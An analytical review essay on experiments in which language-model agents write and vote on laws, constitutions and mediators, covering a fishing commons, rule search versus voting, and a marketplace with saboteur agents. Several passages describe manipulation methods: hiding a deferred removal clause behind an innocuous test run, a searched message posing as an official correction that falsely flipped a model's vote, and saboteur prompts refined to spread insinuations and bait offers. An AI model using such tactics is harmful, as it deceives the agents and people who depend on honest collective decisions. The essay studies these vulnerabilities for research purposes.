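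The author sees what went wrong and may revise the law twice. The validator allows a law to remove any agent as long as one remains, because it enforces only the physics of the game, not fairness. Laws that pass run again every round until the group repeals or amends them. The validator still checks each run, but it corrects a forbidden result instead of rejecting the law.

Voters don't see the code. Their ballot gives the law's name and author, a one-sentence summary that the same language model writes, and a list of what changed in the test run. If the test run removed an agent called Kate, the list includes "Kate: REMOVED from the game".

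But the test run covers only the current state. If a law removes the agent with the smallest catch whenever the stock falls below 20, and the stock is 50 at the time of the vote, the list will contain no removal.

### When self-made laws helped

Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral, mostly small or mid-sized. In each run, one model played all five agents. Each model played five runs per arrangement, for a total of 40 runs per arrangement. A run counts as a success if the group lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. Agents that a law removes don't count as starving, so a group that expels three members and feeds the other two still succeeds.

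Under abundance, 52.5 percent of groups succeeded when they could only talk, and 75 percent when they could also make laws. Rehm ran six such comparisons, and this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.211, compared with 0.035 before correction). The gain also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four of the nine additional successes, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without.

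Laws brought no clear gain when fish were scarce. Under duress, 5 percent of groups succeeded, with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, only one of 40 groups succeeded with laws, and none did without them.

Rehm then changed the fatal setting in three ways. In one version, the treasury started with 100 units. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents together fall short by 7 units per round, so 100 units could cover fourteen rounds, longer than the whole game. The agents still had to pass a law to pay the money out. Success rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. All eleven came from three of the eight models, so a full treasury did not help groups that failed to distribute it well.

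Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also raised success to 27.5 percent, but all eleven successful groups survived by removing members. Reasoning made agents more willing to pass laws of every kind. They adopted 62 percent of their proposals, compared with 24 percent without it. They also seem to have removed more members than they had to. The reasoning groups that lasted twelve rounds, including four in which someone starved, ended with an average of 2.2 agents, although a well-managed lake could have fed four.

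In the third version, one agent could enact laws without a vote. Only 15 percent of these groups succeeded, not significantly more than under majority rule. The dictators enacted every removal law they wrote, so the vote can't be the only obstacle to survival. But they enacted 3.3 laws per run, while the reasoning groups passed 10.6. Rehm notes that separating the effect of concentrated power from that of passing few laws would require a dictator that reasons at length.

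Removals may also have to come early for a group to succeed. Seven groups made their first removal in the first three rounds, and all seven succeeded. Of the six that waited until the seventh round or later, one succeeded. The sample is small, and the groups that acted early may already have been doing better.

### Removal laws fail at the vote

Agents had no trouble thinking of removal. Without extended reasoning or the other changes, they made 2,171 valid proposals across the three settings:

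| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, victim shown on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, no victim shown yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

More than 98 percent of the removal laws identified their targets by a general criterion, such as time in the game, rather than by name. Only the test run showed whom a law would remove, and sometimes it was the agent that had written it. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own removal laws 85 percent of the time when the ballot named another agent, and 3 percent of the time when it named the law's author.

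Many of the laws would also have removed more agents than necessary. Of the 118 removal laws under fatal scarcity whose ballots named victims, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, though removing one would have been enough unless the group had already depleted the lake. Agents due for removal voted for these 91 laws 6 percent of the time, and the other agents 18 percent of the time. The only one that passed, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed four of the five agents, including its author. Three of the four removed agents had voted for it, and nobody in that run starved.

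Other agents have apparently been less reluctant. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that ten Claude agents in a simulation by the startup Emergence cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and agreed 98 percent of the time. In the company's next simulation, agents voted to "kill" one of their own, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). Both accounts rely on the company's own claims.

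In Rehm's experiments, agents' willingness to remove members depended heavily on the prompt. Rehm asked models to vote 5,760 times on a simple law that removes a named agent, varying the scarcity, the victim and a short note at the top of the prompt. Without a note, agents facing fatal scarcity accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and one about self-interest cut it to 2.5 percent. The duty note also praised removal laws and promised a reward for sacrifice, so a sense of duty may not explain the whole rise.

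Votes on removing another agent depended more on procedure than on the harm to that agent. Support for removal fell by 28 percentage points when a note required a documented violation and a prior warning, and by 10 points when a note said that the removed agent would not survive. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) cites related evidence that defaults and suggestions can sway language models much more than they sway people.

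### The same removal, now or later

Laws passed more often when their test run showed no victim than when it identified one, but the two groups of laws may have differed in other ways too. Rehm therefore took one law from the game records and changed only a few details. Mistral Small 4 wrote the law, and its group adopted it under fatal scarcity. When the stock falls to a threshold, the law limits each agent's catch to what it needs to survive. It then removes any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7.

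In the replay, one agent had caught 5 and the others 7, so the law always selected the same victim. Rehm varied the threshold. When it was 4 units above the current stock, the law took effect in the test run, and the ballot listed the victim as removed. When it was 10, well below the current stock, the law did nothing in the test run, and the ballot listed no effects. Each version had a harmless counterpart that raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent.

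The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes on these and one further version. They approved the removal 8 percent of the time when it was immediate and the ballot named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when it was deferred. The matching laws that helped the agent instead received 60 and 63 percent. Support for removal was 52 points lower than support for help in the immediate case, but only 8 points lower in the deferred case. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal in all 60 votes and accepted the deferred one in all 60.

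The voters knew what they were approving. The summary on the deferred ballot said that the law would deactivate agents, and two thirds of the voters who saw it mentioned the removal when explaining their vote. Voters who saw the full source code instead of the summary mentioned the removal more often, in 80 percent of cases, and approved fewer laws of every kind. But they still approved the deferred removal more often than the immediate one, by 35 percent to 4 percent.

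These two versions differ both in when the removal happens and in whether the ballot names anyone. A follow-up experiment separated the two, using a count such as "1 agent" in place of the name, or adding a true statement about who would be removed later:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate removal** | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| **Deferred removal** | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing had a larger effect than naming. Naming an agent on the ballot mainly affected that agent's own vote. Approval of a deferred removal fell from 54 to 15 percent when the ballot named the voter, and from 56 to 51 percent when it named someone else.

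Rehm concludes that agents' laws depend more on how a choice is presented to them than on their ethical beliefs. The effect of naming supports this, because the deferred law was the same whether or not the ballot named its victim. The effect of timing is weaker evidence, because lowering the threshold changes the law itself. A law that removes someone only when the lake is almost empty may never remove anyone, so voters have good reason to object to it less. Across all the live games, including those with a dictator, 24 of the 66 removal laws enacted after a test run with no victim were followed by a removal, compared with 28 of the 31 enacted after a test run with a victim.

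### How a proposer could hide a clause

Rehm did not test a proposer that tried to deceive voters, so how well one would do can only be inferred. The obvious method would be to combine a popular measure, such as catch limits, with a removal that depends on a condition that is false during the vote. Laws can read the round number, so a proposer could, for example, delay the removal until round eight and choose a criterion that a rival is likely to meet. The ballot would list the catch limits but not the removal. Once adopted, the law would run automatically, and the rival would need a majority to repeal it before the removal took effect.

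One adopted law shows how this could look to voters. Qwen 3.5 122B wrote a law that set catch limits and rechecked every round which agents could stay in the game. The test run listed all five agents as active, and the group passed the law unanimously, but two rounds later four of them were out of the game. Nothing suggests that the model planned this outcome.

The replay doesn't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. Its summaries disclosed the removal, but a proposer that controlled the summary could leave it out and would probably win more votes. But agents that expect deception might study the code more carefully than these voters did.

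The closest Rehm's study came to testing an attack was an automated search for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash vote for a removal in a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective message was disguised as an official correction. It falsely claimed that fish were fatally scarce and that the victim had consented and would receive support afterwards. It raised approval from 3 votes in 40 to 37. This was an exploratory test on one model, but it suggests that a dishonest proposer could gain a lot if voters can't check its factual claims.

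A platform could make hidden clauses harder to pass by testing each law in several possible future states as well as the current one. Rehm points out that laws written as code make such previews possible. The ballot could then list who would be removed if the stock fell to 10, or when round eight arrived. However, the results from ballots that named the victim suggest that this would mainly alert the victims. A proposer that targets one agent in a group of five needs only two of the other three votes, and about half of the voters who were neither proposer nor target approved the deferred removal even when the ballot named the victim.

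## Rules agreed in discussion compared with rules found by search

Rehm's agents wrote their laws while the lake was already shrinking. A designer with more time could test many sets of rules in simulation and give the agents the best one. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares the two approaches. Rules found by search aren't agent-designed, but they provide a standard for judging the rules that agents write.

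Six agents, all running on OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B, play in two teams of three. There are three games:

- In the **gridworld**, agents collect wood, stone and gems on a small grid and deliver them to their team's building project. They can also attack and steal.
- In the **public goods game**, each agent gets 10 tokens per round and puts any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. An agent can also pay 1 token to take 3 from somebody else.
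- In the **trading game**, each agent has its own stock of goods and a private list of what it needs, and swaps goods with one partner at a time.

Every ten turns, an overseer removes the worst performer. This is the poorest agent in the public goods game, and the agent that has delivered least or made the least progress towards its goal in the other two games.

The researchers ran each game ten times under each of three arrangements. Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a simple majority to pass. The rest received a finished constitution that a search had produced beforehand. Both kinds of constitution were lists of plain-language rules in the agents' prompts, and no software enforced them.

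In the second arrangement, agents wrote a justification for each proposal and then voted. The paper calls this deliberation, although the researchers had switched off the debate stage.

### How the search works

The score and the search both come from Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Their stability score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C),

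where P is productivity, V is the share of agents still in the game at the end, and C measures conflict. In the public goods game, P is the agents' average wealth divided by what an agent would earn if everybody contributed everything for all 40 rounds. C is the share of tokens spent on punishment.

Suppose all six agents contribute everything in every round. The overseer removes one agent after rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the six play 30 rounds on average and P is 0.75. Two agents survive, so V is one third. The score is 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475. The gridworld lasts 80 turns, which is long enough for the overseer to remove everyone. V is therefore always 0 there, and no group can score above 0.5.

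The search starts from a blank constitution, and a language model proposes changes to it. Six agents then play a full game under the new version. The search keeps versions that score well, and the model revises them using a record of how the agents played. This repeats for 30 iterations. Three populations of ten constitutions develop separately, except that every five iterations the search copies the best fifth of each into a neighbouring population.

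Keeping the populations separate is meant to stop the whole search from settling on one mediocre idea. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, three searches with a single population reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, while two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530.

Kumar and colleagues first compared rules for agents in a 40-turn gridworld, where the highest possible score was 0.6. Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249 and spent 62 percent of their actions on messages. Agents given rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.332. Those given rules found by search, such as "deposit needed resources immediately", scored 0.556 and spent less than 1 percent of their actions on messages. The comparison with Claude is a little unfair, because its prompt described the game but not the score.

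### Results in the three games

Niranjani and colleagues report these average scores:

| | No constitution | Rules the agents voted in | Rules found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Rules found by search clearly did better than voted rules in the first two games. In the gridworld, the voted rules were not reliably better than no rules (p = 0.18). The seven rules that won there are almost the same as those in Kumar and colleagues' study, so that result is hardly an independent second success.

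In the public goods game, the search produced three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less, and announce in every round that you will contribute fully. The average score of 0.472 is almost exactly what a group gets if everyone follows the first rule.

The voting agents were at a disadvantage because they played the first ten rounds without any rules. Nobody had been removed yet, so those rounds made up a third of all the turns that agents took. But this can't explain the whole gap, because a group that played those rounds like the groups without a constitution, and then cooperated perfectly, would have scored about 0.43.

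The rest of the gap probably comes from what the rules required. In the best of these voting groups, the final constitution required agents to contribute 1 to 10 percent of their wealth, with shortfalls to be "automatically adjusted". It also set up a fund for the poorest agents, to be paid out only when inequality was high. An agent can follow a rule like "contribute 10 tokens" by itself, but these rules needed an administrator, and no software existed to collect the money or make the adjustments.

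In the trading game, no arrangement did significantly better than another. Niranjani and colleagues argue that no general rule suits bargaining when needs are private, because whether a swap is good depends on what both partners hold and want. The model already reasons about each offer, so a rule adds little. The search also produced vague rules for this game, such as to accept useful trades and "consider rejecting" others.

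This is plausible, but the search may also have failed because one game per candidate was too few to distinguish good rules from lucky ones. Scores under the same trading constitution ranged from 0.344 to 0.495.

### When contributing destroys value

The researchers then changed the public goods game but kept the rules found by search. At a multiplier of 0.75, 10 contributed tokens become 7.5, so agents do best, individually and as a group, by contributing nothing.

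| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the agents voted in | Rules found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rules found by search went from best to worst because agents kept obeying them. Their productivity score barely changed, but only because it is measured against what full contribution would earn. Each agent's earnings fell from about 15 tokens per round to about 7.5, when it could have kept 10.

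This shows the danger of giving agents a fixed rule with no conditions, but it doesn't show that search has to produce such rules. The researchers let the voting agents see the new multiplier but didn't rerun the search. A search across several multipliers might have found "contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1, and otherwise nothing".

Niranjani and colleagues also conclude that the voted rules adapt to the incentives, since they beat having no constitution at every multiplier. But at a multiplier of exactly 1, their whole benefit seems to be that agents punished one another less. Contributing at this multiplier moves tokens between agents without changing the total, so a group that never punishes scores 0.475 whatever it contributes. Groups without a constitution scored only 0.422, and those with voted rules scored 0.465. Under the rules of the game, only punishment could have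 caused these shortfalls, because each token spent on it removes 4 from the group (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target). However, the paper's appendix lists punishment as zero in all these runs, which doesn't fit the scores.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of contributions at the other multipliers. Groups with voted rules contributed about a third of their tokens at both 1.5 and 0.75, while groups without a constitution went from roughly an eighth at 1.5 to almost nothing at 0.75. If this is right, the agents without rules adapted better to the change and lost only because they wasted more on punishment. Checking the game logs could confirm this.

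Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that agents start with rules found by search and amend them as conditions change. They haven't tested this approach, which would depend on agents being willing to repeal a rule that has stopped working.

### Why no group voted for punishment

The researchers report that in 30 runs with voting, ten in each game, no agent proposed that members should pay to punish one another. They consider this their strongest qualitative finding, because such punishment is a standard way to sustain cooperation and the search had found it. But only the public goods game has an action called punishment, so only ten of the 30 runs offered an obvious opportunity. The published tally also covers only the rules in force at the end of each run, so it would miss failed proposals like those of Rehm's agents, who readily drafted laws to remove members but almost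 never passed them.

Language models sometimes use punishment when somebody else has set it up. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, every agent first chose between a group with no sanctions and a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The agents couldn't talk.

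The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with human participants, and the human figures below come from that experiment. The models shown are a selection from the nine settings tested.

| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
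| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, but relied almost entirely on rewards. The last two models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less and relied more on punishment. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether models that prefer rewards understand deterrence at all. But a group that can cooperate through rewards alone is better off doing so, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens.

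People have faced a similar choice over shared resources. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that groups without rules or communication badly overused the resource, earning 37 percent of the possible maximum when each person had 10 tokens to invest and −3 percent when each had 25. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested three remedies: letting people talk, letting them fine one another, and letting them talk once and then fine one another repeatedly. People mostly fined those who took too much, but sometimes fined those who had held back.

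Who chooses the rules also affects how much people cooperate. *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee) compared 40 groups that harvested a shared resource. Cooperation was strongest when members had voted on the rules and could enforce them with sanctions, and it continued after the researchers took the sanctions away. It was weakest when the researchers imposed the rules and members could enforce them. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, followed imposed rules almost perfectly, even when they cost everybody money. Nobody seems to have repeated the 1992 experiments with language models. Doing so would show whether agents that can talk first also choose to fine one another.

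Niranjani and colleagues attribute the missing punishment rules to a group's reluctance to sanction its own members. That fits poorly with the rules the agents did adopt. In 29 of the 30 runs, the final constitution contained a penalty, such as a smaller share of resources, and one trading group threatened repeat offenders with elimination. Agents voted for penalties against themselves but left the overseer or the software to impose them. They may have preferred this because it seemed to place no burden on them. Peer punishment creates a second dilemma, because each agent would rather let somebody else bear the burden of punishing free-riders.

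Training might also have made the models too agreeable to propose punishment, which would fit the preference for rewards in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment. However, GPT-OSS-120B evidently has no general aversion to punishing. It also wrote the punishment rule during the search, and the scores imply that its agents punished each other when they had no constitution.

The difference most likely comes from the prompts. The search prompt listed the punishment action with its price and effect, and stated that free-riding was each player's best response. The model that evaluated candidate rules even had instructions to consider whether punishment was "strategic rather than wasteful". The prompt for drafting amendments didn't mention punishment, though agents knew about it from playing the game. It told them to review the results, look for patterns in who was being eliminated, and fill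 gaps in the constitution. Researchers could test this explanation easily by adding the same list of actions to the drafting prompt.

The overseer also complicates the comparison with people. It removes the poorest agent, so an agent near the bottom can save itself by paying 1 token to take 3 from a rival. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a rule makes it rational to harm competitors. Agents might then see a law that encouraged punishment as permission to attack, which would give them good reason not to propose it.

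It also isn't clear that the punishment rule had much effect. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the gap between voted rules and rules found by search to its absence, but they never tested the winning constitution without it. In several runs the agents scored exactly what full contribution with no punishment yields. The threat of punishment may have made them contribute, or they may have just followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. All six agents ran on the same model and had the same rules in their prompts, so the punishment rule was never tested against a participant determined to free-ride.

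## Hostile participants in a market with an agent-designed mediator

The agents in most of these experiments were selfish at worst. A marketplace simulation from July 2026 added agents that set out to harm the others. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, produced and bartered goods for 200 rounds under eight arrangements. One was a mediator that the agents had proposed and voted in themselves. The mediator did best, so the researchers then tested it against cleverer saboteurs.

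### One round of honest trade

The market has three goods. Each agent can make only one of them, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from every unit of the other two that it consumes. Its own good is worth nothing to it except in trade. An agent that makes two units and swaps one for a unit of each of the other goods gains 6 and spends 2, for a net gain of 4 in that round. Each one-for-one swap is worth 2 to each side.

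An agent that accepts a trade can take the goods and deliver nothing. The victim has then spent 1 on a unit and received nothing in return, while the cheat gains 3 and keeps its own unit to offer to another agent. The cheat can't hoard for long, because a fifth of every agent's stock spoils each round.

This is the traders' dilemma again, except that the agents meet repeatedly. They trade only with their neighbours in a network, can send messages, and see each partner's past behaviour. A public ledger records the trades.

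The first saboteurs followed a fixed program that offered trades but never delivered. Four joined at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151, when they made up 16 of the 34 agents.

### Eight arrangements

The figures below add up, round by round, the utility of the average honest agent.

| Arrangement | What it added to the market | Rounds 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | Total |
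|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator that carries out trades for agents that delegate | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents may drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator | Software warns, fines and suspends persistent offenders | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1209 |
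| Contracting | A penalty for failing to deliver under a signed contract | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1130 |
| Reputation | Public scores | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1105 |
| Court | Agents may pay 1 to file a complaint, and a guilty party pays 5 | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents may pay 1 to take 3 from anyone | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

With the mediator, the average honest agent earned about 7.8 per round, nearly twice the worked example. With communication alone it earned about 6.

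The fixed-program saboteurs did little damage, because a saboteur that never delivers is easy to recognise from its record. Even when saboteurs made up almost half the market, honest agents that could only talk earned just 11 percent less than they had before any saboteurs joined.

Mediation was already 41 points ahead of communication alone after 50 rounds, before any saboteur joined, and its lead over the last 50 rounds was 124. The researchers interpret mediation's rise from 359 to 407 as active recovery under pressure. The rise could also be ordinary learning, since agents get to know their partners over 200 rounds. The comparison didn't include a full-length run without saboteurs, which would separate the two explanations.

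The researchers attribute the poor result of costly sanctions to agents leaving the punishing to one another, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody punished, nobody would lose anything, and the market should have done about as well as with communication alone. Instead, it earned 129 points less in the first 50 rounds, with no saboteurs present. Either honest agents were wasting utility by punishing one another, or the threat of punishment made them trade less.

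### How much the agents designed

Each agent proposed a mediator before trading began, and the group chose one by approval voting, as in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. Each proposal specified what the mediator should do if both parties to a trade delegated to it, and what it should do if only one did. In each case, the agents could choose one of three actions for the mediator: carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference if the two sides had offered unequal quantities, or cancel the trade.

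That allows only nine mediators. The prompt for proposals also included a sample answer, a mediator that carried out the trade if both parties delegated and cancelled it if only one did. This is the market version of the traders' plan, and probably the best of the nine. The agents then read in the voting prompt that cancelling one-sided trades prevents exploitation. The experiment therefore tests how a sensible mediator performs in a hostile market, but provides little evidence about whether agents could have invented one.

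Most of the protection comes from the mediator's cancelling clause. An honest agent that trades directly with a saboteur loses the unit it hands over, which cost 1 to make. If it delegates and the saboteur doesn't, the mediator cancels the trade, and the honest agent keeps its unit and loses at most 0.2 to spoilage. If both delegate, neither can cheat.

Agents sent 57.8 percent of their trades through the mediator, and the researchers found no defection in the direct trades. They suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating there too, but a program that always cheats can't be deterred. More likely, honest agents used the mediator for strangers and dealt directly with partners they already trusted. The prompt encouraged this by describing delegation as an agent's strongest tool against defection and recommending it for partners with a bad record. If agents under the other arrangements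 got no comparable advice, some of the mediator's lead may come from the prompt.

The gains from mediation were also fairly unequal. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same, was 0.221, compared with 0.068 for the regulator.

### Why contracts fell behind

Under contracting, one agent proposed a contract for a trade, and the other reviewed it and signed or refused. An agent that signed and then failed to deliver paid its victim a penalty.

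Agents drew up 4,817 contracts. Their partners rejected 723 and let 725 expire without a reply. Agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21.3 percent. With contracts, the market completed 2,717 trades over the whole run, compared with 12,563 with communication alone and 8,330 with the mediator.

The researchers give three reasons: self-interested agents treated the penalty clause as a risk to themselves, breaches made them warier of signing again, and the extra stages gave them more chances to refuse. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), which tests how language models negotiate and carry out contracts written in ordinary language, also found that the models broke their contracts when it was convenient. In the marketplace, however, the 21.3 percent breach rate includes any contracts that saboteurs signed. Saboteurs never deliver, so the honest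 agents' breach rate may have been much lower.

The researchers say that contracting "collapses", which is true of the number of trades but not of what agents earned. Agents with contracts made barely a fifth as many trades as agents with communication alone but earned only 7 percent less, so their trades must have been larger or more reliable. The extra procedure was a burden mainly when there were no hostile participants, and the earnings gap closed as the market became more dangerous. Contracting was 47 points behind in the first 50 rounds, then 23, then 13, and in the last 50 rounds it was 4 points ahead.

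That helps reconcile this result with *CoopEval*, where contracts ranked first. There, one vote and one round of signatures covered the whole game, whereas marketplace agents needed a new contract for every trade. Contracts also had more room to increase cooperation in *CoopEval*, because its agents nearly always defected without a mechanism. The marketplace agents already cooperated a good deal because they dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly.

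In *CoopEval*, mediators were less effective with weaker models, which failed to delegate, and in a game with three players. The marketplace also avoided both problems, because every agent ran on the same model and every trade had two parties.

The marketplace comparison is therefore partly between a standing rule and one that agents must renegotiate for each deal. A fairer test would compare the mediator with a standing contract, adopted once by vote, that fined every failed delivery. Such a contract might work as well as the mediator.

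### Six versions of an attack

In the second phase, DeepSeek-V3 also ran the saboteurs. The researchers wrote a prompt for them, saw how much damage the saboteurs did to the market with the mediator, and revised the prompt five times.

| Version | Approach | Total honest utility | Change from fixed-program saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple instruction to sabotage | 1773 | +14.0% |
| 2 | General disinformation | 1489 | −4.3% |
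| 3 | False claims tied to real trades | 1452 | −6.7% |
| 4 | Focus on well-connected agents | 1519 | −2.4% |
| 5 | Lies to both sides of a partnership | 1519 | −2.4% |
| 6 | Insinuations about motives, plus bait offers | 1350 | −13.3% |

General accusations failed because honest agents could check them against the ledger. In the last version, saboteurs instead mentioned a real trade and added a claim about the partner's intentions, for example that it kept its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could confirm the trade in the ledger but couldn't use it to refute the claim. Saboteurs sent 1,099 private messages of this kind. They also made 766 attractive offers that they did not intend to honour, which wasted the honest agents' production and took up room in their prompts.

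The damage came mostly from honest agents losing trust in each other. Between rounds 51 and 100, they made 1,367 trades among themselves, compared with 1,912 when the saboteurs followed the fixed program. A mediator can't prevent this loss, because it protects only the trades that agents are still willing to propose. Two honest agents who agreed to trade could still delegate and each earn the usual 2 per swap. According to the researchers, earnings dipped whenever new saboteurs arrived and recovered within 10 to 20 rounds.

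The software controlled the saboteurs' production and made them cheat on every trade, so the language model decided only what they said and how they voted. No saboteur could build trust by delivering honestly for 50 rounds and then cheat on one large order, which would be an obvious strategy against agents that rely on track records.

### Testing "bent but not broken"

The researchers conclude that the mediator can be "bent but not broken". They call a mechanism adversarially robust if, under the strongest attack, honest agents' total utility is higher with the mechanism than without it.

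An agent that never produces or trades earns 0, so a positive total shows only that taking part was better than not taking part. All eight arrangements, even costly sanctions, passed this easy test against the fixed-program saboteurs.

The researchers didn't test the second half of the definition, which is more demanding. Every run in the second phase used the mediator. They never released the sixth version on a market with communication alone, so there is no figure to compare with 1350. The total of 1209 comes from the easier saboteurs. Since the attack works through messages, it would probably hurt a market with only messages at least as much, and the mediator might then look better than it does now. But this is a guess, and the definition depends on that comparison.

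The effect of the attack is also uncertain, because the researchers ran each version only once. The first version raised the honest agents' utility by 217 points, while the sixth lowered it by 206. The researchers suggest that clumsy saboteurs in the first version gave the honest agents more trading opportunities, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

If none of the attacks made any difference, the six totals and the original 1556 would vary only by chance. Their standard deviation is about 129, and 1350 is 1.3 standard deviations below their average, roughly where the lowest of seven random draws would fall. The drop in trades between honest agents is a reason to think the attack did work, but it comes from the same run.

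The same caution applies to the ranking of the arrangements, which also rests on single runs. Mediation's lead of 347 points over communication alone is large by this standard, but communication and contracting are only 79 points apart, and a second set of runs could reverse their order.

### Saboteurs with a vote

The agents chose their mediator before round 1, and the first saboteurs arrived at round 51. The attack prompt included instructions to propose and support mediators without the cancelling clause, but the saboteurs never had the opportunity. The study therefore tested an agent-designed rule under attack, but not the process of designing it.

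*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of informal norms among language models, has the same limitation. Its adversaries replace ordinary members at rounds 10 and 20, after the group has formed expectations and relationships.

In a marketplace vote held after round 151, 16 saboteurs could all have approved the same harmful mediator. To beat it outright, at least 17 of the 18 honest agents would have had to approve the same alternative. Because delegation is voluntary, honest agents could ignore a bad mediator, which would leave them roughly where they are with communication alone. On the totals above, they would then lose about 22 percent, more than they lost to the strongest attack.

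The constitution-writing experiment in *Can AI agents make law?* included a hostile agent from the start in half of its 40 sessions. This agent, the "Hegemon", opposed the other five characters and drafted, debated and voted alongside them. The researchers found no effect on the finished texts, which covered the same themes in similar proportions with and without the Hegemon.

This is weak reassurance, because one vote in six can't defeat anything under majority rule, and in two of the six model families the Hegemon voted for every provision and wrote proposals as cooperative as everyone else's. The measurements could also have missed its influence. The Hegemon supplied 7 percent of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, but it was present in only half the sessions, so its share in those sessions must have been around 14 percent, about the same as most of the others'.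 Comparing themes wouldn't reveal whether one of those clauses was a trap.

Speaking order mattered more than hostility. The character that always proposed first supplied 36 percent of the traceable clauses, more than twice the share of any other character. A saboteur might achieve more by arranging to speak first than by voting no.

The evidence on larger numbers of hostile voters comes from simulations without language models. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) models a process by which citizens would write a constitution for a national AI model. The rule-writers are people, represented by fixed probabilities, but the arithmetic would apply to agents too. A thousand citizens propose provisions, and a committee of 50 votes on them. Developers, who are always honest, hold half the seats, and citizens drawn by lot hold the rest. Honest members recognise a harmful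 provision 85 percent of the time, and hostile members vote for it 95 percent of the time.

If a share b of the citizens is hostile, the expected share of votes for a harmful provision is

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × [(1 − b) × 0.15 + b × 0.95] = 0.15 + 0.4b.

This reaches one half when b is about 0.88. In the simulations, the process worked reliably until 55 percent of citizens were hostile and trying to pass harmful provisions. Beltoft and colleagues define "reliably" as at least 90 percent of the adopted text being harmless in at least 95 percent of runs. The practical limit is lower than 88 percent partly because the committee sits for the whole run, so one unlucky draw does lasting damage. At 60 percent, the typical run still looked fine, but more than a quarter of runs had failed.

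The honest half of the committee accounts for most of this. Without the guaranteed seats, the expected vote for harmful provisions becomes 0.15 + 0.8b, which reaches a majority once 44 percent of citizens are hostile. An open marketplace has no members that everyone knows to be honest.

The 85 percent accuracy matters just as much. Rehm's fishing agents often approved a removal that would happen later, and a careful saboteur would write clauses of that kind. If honest members recognised them only 60 percent of the time, harmful provisions could be expected to win a majority with 36 percent of citizens hostile, even with half the seats safe.

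Hostile citizens could also flood the committee with false claims that a provision was controversial. Compared with the other attack, this let in a much smaller amount of harmful text, but it also let through fewer harmless proposals, 40 percent rather than 67 percent (both averaged over all levels of hostility). The committee could handle 20 items per round and received 20 new proposals per round, so every extra claim lengthened the queue. The marketplace saboteurs' bait offers exploited a similar limit on attention.

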